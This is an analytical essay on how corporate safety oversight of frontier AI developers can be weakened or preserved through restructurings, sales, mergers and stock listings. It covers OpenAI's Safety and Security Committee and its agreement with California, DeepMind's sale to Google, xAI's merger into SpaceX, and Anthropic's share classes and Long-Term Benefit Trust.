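The end of the profit limit probably matters more. Under a limit of 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. As Obsolete observes, the limit would have had an effect only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, and investors would have had little reason to push for its removal unless they thought that possible. OpenAI would be most likely to earn that much if it had built extremely powerful AI, which is also when a careless release could do the most damage. Investors now have much more to gain from a launch in that situation than they did under the limit.

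The Foundation has its own financial interest in rapid growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain interprets this as within 15 years and warns that it could bias the SSC toward speed. OpenAI's wording, "after 15 years", could instead mean a single test at the end of that period. Either way, a delay of a few weeks would barely affect the outcome, but a pause of a year or two might change it. A charter that tells committee members to ignore the parent's return on its shares should also cover any warrant.

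### Who can undo each protection

A company can weaken a protection after a restructuring without breaking any promise, if the promise allows changes. The table shows who can undo each of OpenAI's protections under the California memorandum, who else has to consent, and how much warning outsiders would get.

| Protection | Who could undo it | Outside consent needed | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|---|
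| Foundation's power to choose PBC directors (paragraph 2) | The Foundation's board, by giving up its Class N stock | None | 21 days, if this counts as a change of control |
| The six approval rights (paragraph 7) | The Foundation's board, in the same way | None | 21 days, on the same condition |
| The PBC's mission | The PBC, with the Foundation's approval | None | 21 days |
| The mission-only duty | The PBC, with the Foundation's approval | Arguably California's | No clear requirement |
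| The contract containing the approval right | The Foundation and the PBC | Arguably California's, if they removed the right altogether | A copy of material amendments, "promptly" |
| The SSC's authority | The Foundation's board | Arguably California's, for the power to halt releases | "Advance notice" of no stated length |
| The SSC's membership | The Foundation's board | None | None |
| The memorandum itself | OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general together | California's | Not applicable |

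The Foundation's control of the PBC depends on one asset, its Class N stock. Paragraph 2 of the memorandum lets the Foundation choose PBC directors "so long as" it holds that stock, and paragraph 7 has the same condition. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the stock.

If the board did so, the mission-only duty and the SSC's powers would not end automatically, because the paragraphs containing them do not mention Class N stock. But they would probably not last long, because the Foundation could no longer replace PBC directors who ignored the committee or refuse an amendment removing the mission-only duty from the PBC's certificate. The PBC did not sign the memorandum, so California would have to bring its claim against a nonprofit that no longer controlled the company.

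To sell control, the board would need a reason that fits its duty to the mission. It could plausibly argue that a sale at a high price would give it money to spend on making AI safer. Even Obsolete, which is very critical of OpenAI, once suggested that the nonprofit might serve its mission better as a fully independent organisation with $150 billion to lobby for binding safeguards. That argument would be weaker now, because the SSC has powers that a lobbying group could not replace. The board may face the question soon, since in June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

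Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period does not begin until the notice includes all material facts. The attorney general can request more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

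These rights are useful, but they are not a veto. An attorney general who objected would have three weeks to persuade the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under paragraph 24. By comparison, Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year. The state would also have to show that the change broke the memorandum or the directors' duty to the mission, not just that it was unwise.

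The list of changes that require 21 days' notice includes moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California, but not changing what the SSC can do. For material changes to the committee's authority, paragraph 11 requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period. Read literally, this would let the Foundation's board notify the attorney general one day and narrow the committee's authority the next. A judge might well decide that notice has to leave reasonable time to respond, but by then the change would already be in force. The right to hire experts at OpenAI's expense does not apply to these changes either.

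The Foundation's board granted the committee its authority, and a board can generally amend what it has granted. Nine of the 11 people who would vote on such an amendment also sit on the PBC's board.

The power to halt releases has some extra protection because the memorandum provides that the SSC "will continue to have" it. This is best read as letting the board change the committee's other powers after giving notice, but not abolish this one while the memorandum is in force. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of "any material changes" implies a right to make them, and the memorandum does not settle the question.

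The contract that gives the committee its approval right is less secure. Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to provide material amendments to the attorney general "promptly", which means after the two boards have agreed on them. California could argue that an amendment narrowing the right also changes the committee's authority and therefore needs advance notice. The argument is good, but OpenAI may disagree, and the attorney general would learn of the disagreement only when the amendment arrived.

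Removing the mission-only duty would require an amendment to the PBC's certificate. According to Not For Private Gain, the duty is in Article III, the article on public benefit, which the PBC cannot amend without the Foundation's approval. But the 21-day list covers changes to the PBC's mission, and the PBC could delete the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues without changing the mission itself. The deletion would probably violate paragraph 8, but the attorney general might first learn of it from the public filing.

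The easiest way for a board to weaken the SSC is to leave its written powers in place and replace its members with people who would not use them. The memorandum does not require notice when members are replaced, and it sets a condition only for the chair.

The memorandum has no expiry date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone. But attorneys general are elected, and a successor with other priorities could agree to end it without a hearing or public notice. Delaware's separate statement contains most of the same commitments, which gives some protection if that happens.

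Most of these weaknesses would have been easy to fix. An attorney general negotiating a similar agreement should put changes to the committee's authority, its contract, its membership and the directors' duty on the same list as a change of control. Any reduction in the committee's powers should also need the consent of the directors who sit only on the parent's board. At OpenAI, that would give Kolter and Christiano a veto over reductions in their own committee's powers, and it would constrain the company only if it wanted to weaken the committee.

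### How the parties judged the outcome

Jennings said she had three aims: to keep the safety mission from giving way to the PBC's financial interests, to maintain the nonprofit's control, and to get the nonprofit fair treatment in the deal. She clearly achieved part of the first, since the PBC's directors are barred from considering profit on safety issues. The nonprofit kept control on paper, though it now controls the business mainly by choosing the people who run it. Outsiders can't judge whether the deal treated the nonprofit fairly, because OpenAI has not disclosed the warrant's terms or the details of the old profit limits.

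California Attorney General Bonta also emphasized that the concessions protected charitable assets and kept OpenAI in the state. He promised to keep "a close eye" on the company's adherence to its mission, and he followed through by suing it within 13 months, although the suit does not appear to rely on the memorandum.

OpenAI presented the outcome as continuity. In the announcement, Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, wrote, "The OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit business" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI converts to public benefit corporation, clearing way for future IPO*, 2025). That is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the restructuring changed what control involves. The OpenAI Foundation acknowledged in September 2026 that the attorneys general had "helped strengthen the governance framework".

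OpenAI's main argument for restructuring was that it would help raise money. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance, according to Obsolete. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote that the restructuring had paved the way for the Foundation to get "significant resources". The $122 billion that OpenAI raised that month shows that investors like the new structure, but not that they would have refused the old one. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued that a limit on returns as high as 100 times the investment did not really restrict fundraising.

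Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. In November 2025 it called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. In September 2026 it described the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", while noting that the nonprofit had kept its critical responsibility for safety. These judgments are consistent because the first compares the outcome with the December 2024 plan and the second compares it with OpenAI's previous structure.

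Obsolete argues that the final plan largely gave OpenAI what it had wanted from its first attempt to sideline the nonprofit. This seems right about the profit limit, which disappeared under every version, but too harsh about safety, because the nonprofit can now stop a release, which it could not have done under the first plan. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He thinks the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap between the boards, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

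### Compliance in the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 commitments. The table groups these ratings and adds what has happened since.

| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Developments since |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; identical missions; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases | None known |
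| Presumed compliant (8) | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets held in California; the six approval rights; the SSC's place and approval right; its chair's role; meetings with officials; 21 days' notice; training for dual directors | None known |
| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | None known |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | The mission-only duty; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent PBC directors | California sued over safety incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about them |
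| Uncertain (1) | PBC committees of independent directors, and conflict-of-interest policies | None known |
| Too early to judge (2) | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual mission report | Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September; the report does not appear to have been published by early December |

The first two rows make OpenAI look better than the evidence justifies. "Presumed compliant" means the coalition saw no sign of a breach, but for several of these commitments outsiders would see no evidence of either compliance or breach. For example, if the PBC's managers had stopped asking for the SSC's approval in January, the public record would look the same.

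OpenAI is rated as complying on the Class N stock because the Foundation still holds the stock and the powers attached to it. The rating would be the same if the Foundation never used those powers, whatever the PBC did. A month later, the *OpenAI Report Card* made a similar distinction when it graded nonprofit control, finding that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

Some of the unfavourable ratings are debatable too. The rating on independent directors reflects their business ties, but the PBC's board decides which ties matter, so OpenAI may have complied with a weak requirement. Christiano's appointment does not affect this rating because he is only an observer on the PBC's board. Other officials have also taken up conflicts of interest. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general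 have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to scrutinise Altman's business dealings.

California's suit gives some support to the coalition's doubts about the mission-only duty. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Proving this would not by itself establish a breach of the duty, but evidence from the case could show whether anyone weighed the cost of better safeguards against the mission or against revenue.

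The attorneys general could quickly check most of the "presumed" commitments. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter. At the next meeting, officials could ask for the current version of the approval-right contract, the dates when the SSC last used its approval right, and a list of the PBC board meetings Kolter has attended.

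## What a merger, sale or stock market listing does to safety oversight

OpenAI's restructuring took more than a year, and two attorneys general negotiated its terms. Most sales, mergers and listings involve no official whose job is to protect the mission. A safety committee can lose its power in such a deal without a vote to abolish it. A buyer can replace the board that appoints the committee's members, or a merger can dissolve the company whose board they sit on. Founders can also use a listing's new share structure to strengthen their position against the people who oversee them.

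### A sale: DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Google agreed, but neither company disclosed who sat on the board or what powers it had. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes a board meeting at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015, which Elon Musk attended. That December, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a direct competitor of DeepMind. There is no public record of a second board meeting.

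Google's promise of an ethics board for DeepMind may have been stronger on paper than it looked. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that, before the sale, the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. This is a greater power than halting a release, but it would begin only once somebody accepted that AGI existed. Until then, the agreement as reported gave the board no say over ordinary products.

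The agreement would also have been hard to enforce, because after the sale DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent company. OpenAI's contract for the SSC's approval right is also between a parent and a subsidiary, but there the parent is the one with the duty to the mission, which is the better arrangement.

DeepMind's managers spent years seeking a firmer arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted an independent legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to the newspaper, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

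DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they signed the deal with Google. Afterwards they depended on Google's money. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million and a £1.1 billion debt that Google waived. A developer that wants a safety board to survive a sale should therefore appoint the board's members, publish its charter and fund its budget before the deal closes. Somebody other than the buyer should fill vacancies, and somebody outside both companies should be able to sue.

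Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, got much of this when Unilever bought it in 2000. The sale agreement created an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board backed ending sales in the occupied West Bank, and it sued Unilever when Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee. The agreement protected the board less well after Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new listed company in 2025. The new owner introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made the board's long-serving chair ineligible.

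*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the Ben & Jerry's case to warn investors that guardians of a mission may damage a business they do not own. The case is mildly encouraging for anyone designing a safety committee, because the trouble the board caused its owner shows that it had some power.

Directors of a PBC also have more freedom to refuse a buyer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest against the price. They could still have chosen to sell, so a developer that wants protection from a bad buyer should give a vote on the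 sale to a body with a duty to the mission.

### A merger: xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, roughly that state's version of a PBC. The company had given up that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

A company can easily drop its benefit status when one person controls the votes and no outside official has to be notified. Delaware is not much stricter. Until 2020 it required two-thirds of the votes to end public benefit corporation (PBC) status, but a simple majority is now enough unless the company's certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold. Anyone relying on a developer's PBC status should check the certificate for a higher threshold, and periodically confirm the status in the state's records rather than on the company's website.

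xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined company in a deal that valued it at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX then went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

It is unclear what board-level safety oversight remained after xAI merged with SpaceX. There is no public evidence that xAI had a board safety committee, so the merger may not have removed one. But it did move responsibility for xAI's work to SpaceX's directors, who also oversee rockets and satellites. By the deal's figures, AI was about a fifth of the combined business.

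SpaceX's listing makes the question easier to answer than it was when xAI was private, because a listed company publishes a prospectus, committee charters and an annual proxy statement. But "safety" in a rocket company's documents may well refer to launches and factory accidents, and a committee of experienced aerospace engineers could satisfy such a charter without ever seeing a model evaluation.

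The legal form of a merger affects what survives. If one company merges into another, its contracts generally pass to the surviving company, but its board and that board's committees cease to exist. If the target instead becomes a subsidiary, its board still exists legally, but the buyer normally replaces the directors. A committee that exists only by board resolution is therefore less secure than one with a contractual right against the company. The contract can also bind successors and require any buyer to set up an equivalent committee before the deal closes.

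### A listing: Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company has raised in a public offering. Its filing of 26 October describes five classes of stock, of which only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, at one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
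| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

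The F and T shares control different decisions, so their percentages cannot be added together. The founders' share also carries the right to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of it. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% but still have 50.1% of the general votes, which new share issues cannot dilute.

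Two events can weaken the founders' control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the F share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shares, which would leave the decision to investors. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it may operate without a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. It can choose to have them anyway, and its proxy statement should show whether it does. No exchange rule requires a listed company to have an AI safety committee.

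### Counting votes on a seven-seat board

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Those four have a majority of one, but only if every seat is filled and they all vote together. The table shows how easily that majority can be lost, assuming that the two groups of directors disagree and nobody is absent.

| Situation | Trust-elected directors | Other votes | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
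| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust-elected directors |
| One trust-elected director sides with the others | 3 | 4 | The others |
| One trust seat vacant, with the tie-break that applied before the listing | 3 | 3 | The side the chief executive takes |
| One trust seat vacant, with no tie-break | 3 | 3 | Whoever wants no decision, because a tied motion fails |

Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 14 April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. But loops recounts that Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust therefore had its majority for only weeks, after almost three years without one.

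During the vacancy, the three other directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. The tie-break applied only if the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. It presumably would not have covered a vote on dismissing him, but it could have covered an ordinary disagreement about a launch, which would hardly count as a conflict.

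Anyone assessing the listed company should check whether its new charter keeps this rule. Even without it, a tie could favour management, because three votes out of six would not block a launch if executives may proceed unless the board stops them.

The trust's choice of four of the seven directors is also limited. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the proposed charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. Without that approval, the seat may stay empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. A charter could prevent this by letting the trust fill an empty seat temporarily after, say, 60 days.

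The trust elected Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell to the board. They owe the company the same balancing duty as every other director, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote on a model.

### Who decides on a launch at Anthropic

The filing shows that Anthropic's board has a committee whose remit includes safety, which had been an open question. Sharma writes that a "safety and risk committee" helps oversee the safety and security of models. That wording does not indicate that the committee can stop a release.

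Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer, at least in its process for risk reports, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan for development or deployment can go ahead.

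There is an exception when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. So besides electing directors and requesting outside reviews, the trust can refuse its approval, and under the policy the plan should then not proceed.

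This trigger is well chosen because competitive pressure makes "someone else will do it anyway" the most tempting argument, and it could come up often in a close race. But someone has to judge whether a report relies "heavily" on that argument. If managers decide this, they can avoid needing the trust's approval by basing the case on something else. The approval rule is also only part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, and moving it into the charter would make it much harder to remove.

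Anthropic's IPO filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is too strong as a general description.

The trustees might not learn about a model's risks before its launch. The certificate in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Releasing a model to customers is not obviously a "transfer" of it. The trust also gets briefings every few months under the scaling policy, but these could easily come after a launch. To fix this, the trustees should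 receive the risk report for every major model a fixed number of days before release, whether or not they have to approve the release.

The policy may soon face a test. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an amended filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules just as the company begins reporting to public investors every quarter. The amended filing left the governance structure unchanged.

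Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure from those investors. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contract. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose financing as well as sales.

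Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model a 90-day delay. Anthropic seems able to afford one. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was $17 billion, and one late model would put only part of that at risk. Funding contracts deserve more attention than cash reserves, and a safety committee should see any funding agreement with a revenue target before the company signs it.

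### The votes that can amend or end the trust's powers

An older Anthropic charter let stockholders with 85% of the votes change the trust's terms. Writers often cite this figure, but it should not be applied to the listed company.

When Anthropic created the trust, it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's legal designers, describes a threshold that would rise as the trust gained seats. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, puts the final threshold at 85% of voting power from November 2025. A second route began with 75% of the founders' own voting stock.

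By September 2026 the certificate had changed, and loops found no provision in it that let other stockholders override the trust. The only mechanism there, which converts Class T stock into ordinary shares, required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Any power to end the trust over its objection would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Anthropic published the trust agreement (exhibit 99.1) and the listed company's charter (exhibit 3.3) with its October filing. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes only on limited matters. The exact majorities are in the two exhibits, which are a more reliable source for the threshold than older summaries.

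The listing would have changed the effect of the 85% threshold even if Anthropic had kept it. Before the listing, outside investors could in principle have assembled most of an 85% majority. Now the founders' company has 50.1% of the general votes and all other stockholders together have 49.9%, so no general vote can succeed if the founders' company opposes it. With the founders' company in favor, a proposal would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, to reach 85%.

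This also affects an argument Fried and Reiter made in May, before the October filing. They considered Anthropic's structure less likely than OpenAI's to produce a destructive fight between investors and guardians, partly because, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. If ending the trust now requires the support of founders and employees, investors can no longer do it alone, and Anthropic looks somewhat more like OpenAI to them.

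Enforcing the trust agreement is hard for outsiders too. Sharma reports that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a full year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Someone who bought in the offering could not qualify before November 2027. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. If the founders broke it, enforcement would in practice depend on the trustees.

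### Two views of founder control

The argument for the founders' share is that somebody will control a listed company, and public investors would probably be worse for safety than the founders. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so an activist fund cannot win an election by promising faster launches. A hostile bidder cannot buy control on the market either. The founders also have less to gain from a rising share price than most controlling owners, provided they do give most of their shares away.

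That protects the company from its investors but not from its founders, who might want to move fast for reasons other than money. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic makes AI-driven AI research the core of its business plan, claims it will lose to its rivals without it, and rules out slowing down alone. Founders who sincerely believe this could overrule a cautious trust for the sake of the mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really think their work is for the good of humanity.

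Requiring the employees' agreement is a partial safeguard, because many of them joined Anthropic out of concern about AI risk. They know the models better than outside stockholders do, and might refuse to help remove a trust that was doing its job. But they also own shares, work for the founders, and stand to lose from a long pause. At OpenAI in November 2023, Sam Altman returned largely because employees revolted. Class E stock gives Anthropic's employees a formal vote in a similar conflict. According to Rijo, holders lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor, so employees who do so in protest also lose their vote.

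An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Publishing the agreement answers the complaint about secrecy, but the doubt about the trust's power still has some force when applied to founders and employees instead of stockholders. The trust's independence also depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called their selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees.

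Founder control helps protect Anthropic's safety oversight from a takeover or an investor revolt, but leaves it vulnerable in a dispute with the founders. A dispute with the founders seems more likely in the next few years, since they run the company and investors have so few votes. The trust would be stronger if the board needed its consent to abolish the safety and risk committee or change the committee's responsibilities. An ordinary board majority can presumably do both now, and the trust can lose that majority through a single vacancy.

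### What OpenAI's listing would have to preserve

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, but it does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December. US rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so outsiders may have only a few weeks to read it.

Companies usually adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list, as Anthropic did. The new certificate can omit an existing clause without any announcement. The table shows which of its terms to compare with the current ones.

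| What to preserve | Where it is now | What to look for in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| The Class N stock's power to appoint and remove directors | The PBC's certificate | An expiry date, a minimum shareholding, or a new class that also elects directors |
| The SSC's approval right | An unpublished contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC | The contract itself among the exhibits, and any term that ends it on listing |
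| The mission-only duty | Article III of the PBC's certificate | The full sentence excluding stockholders' interests "or any other interest" |
| The SSC's power to halt releases | The memorandum with California, and a board consent of 2024 | Whether the risk factors warn investors that the committee can stop a launch |

OpenAI could not create a founders' share like Anthropic's without the Foundation's approval, because the Foundation has to consent to new stock that votes on directors. An ordinary sale of shares would not transfer the power to choose directors, so it would probably not count as a change of control or require 21 days' notice to California's attorney general.

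A listing could still weaken the Foundation's protection against the two-thirds stockholder vote that can remove a PBC director. If the Foundation's stake is now about 22%, the other stockholders cannot reach two-thirds as long as Microsoft keeps its large stake and votes with the Foundation. If Microsoft sold its shares on the open market, stockholders other than the Foundation would hold about 78%, enough to remove a director without the Foundation's votes. Removing the two-thirds rule before the listing would be the cleanest solution.

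The greater danger is that OpenAI asks to change the terms. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the paper with Reiter, told Fortune that if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation, "it wouldn't surprise me if OpenAI goes back to the attorneys general" to have the 2025 agreement modified. This is speculation, and OpenAI has made no such request in public, but it has a clear incentive to make one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) tells investors that OpenAI's directors must ignore them entirely on safety and security, and some buyers will want a lower price because of that.

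Directors who sit on both boards would be on both sides of such a request. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of them, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The attorneys general can refuse to reopen the safety terms, because the memorandum cannot end without California's written agreement. They would be wise to announce this refusal before a prospectus appears, so that investors account for the terms when they price the shares. Weakening the terms after the listing would benefit stockholders who had bought at a price the terms had lowered, and strengthening them would hurt people who had relied on the published documents.

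A listing would also make more of a company's important contracts public. Anthropic's trust agreement stayed secret for three years until the company included it as an exhibit to its filing. US securities rules generally require a company to file its important contracts, though it can black out confidential details that are not material. The contract behind the SSC's approval right determines who can stop OpenAI's main product, so it is hard to see how the company could call it immaterial.
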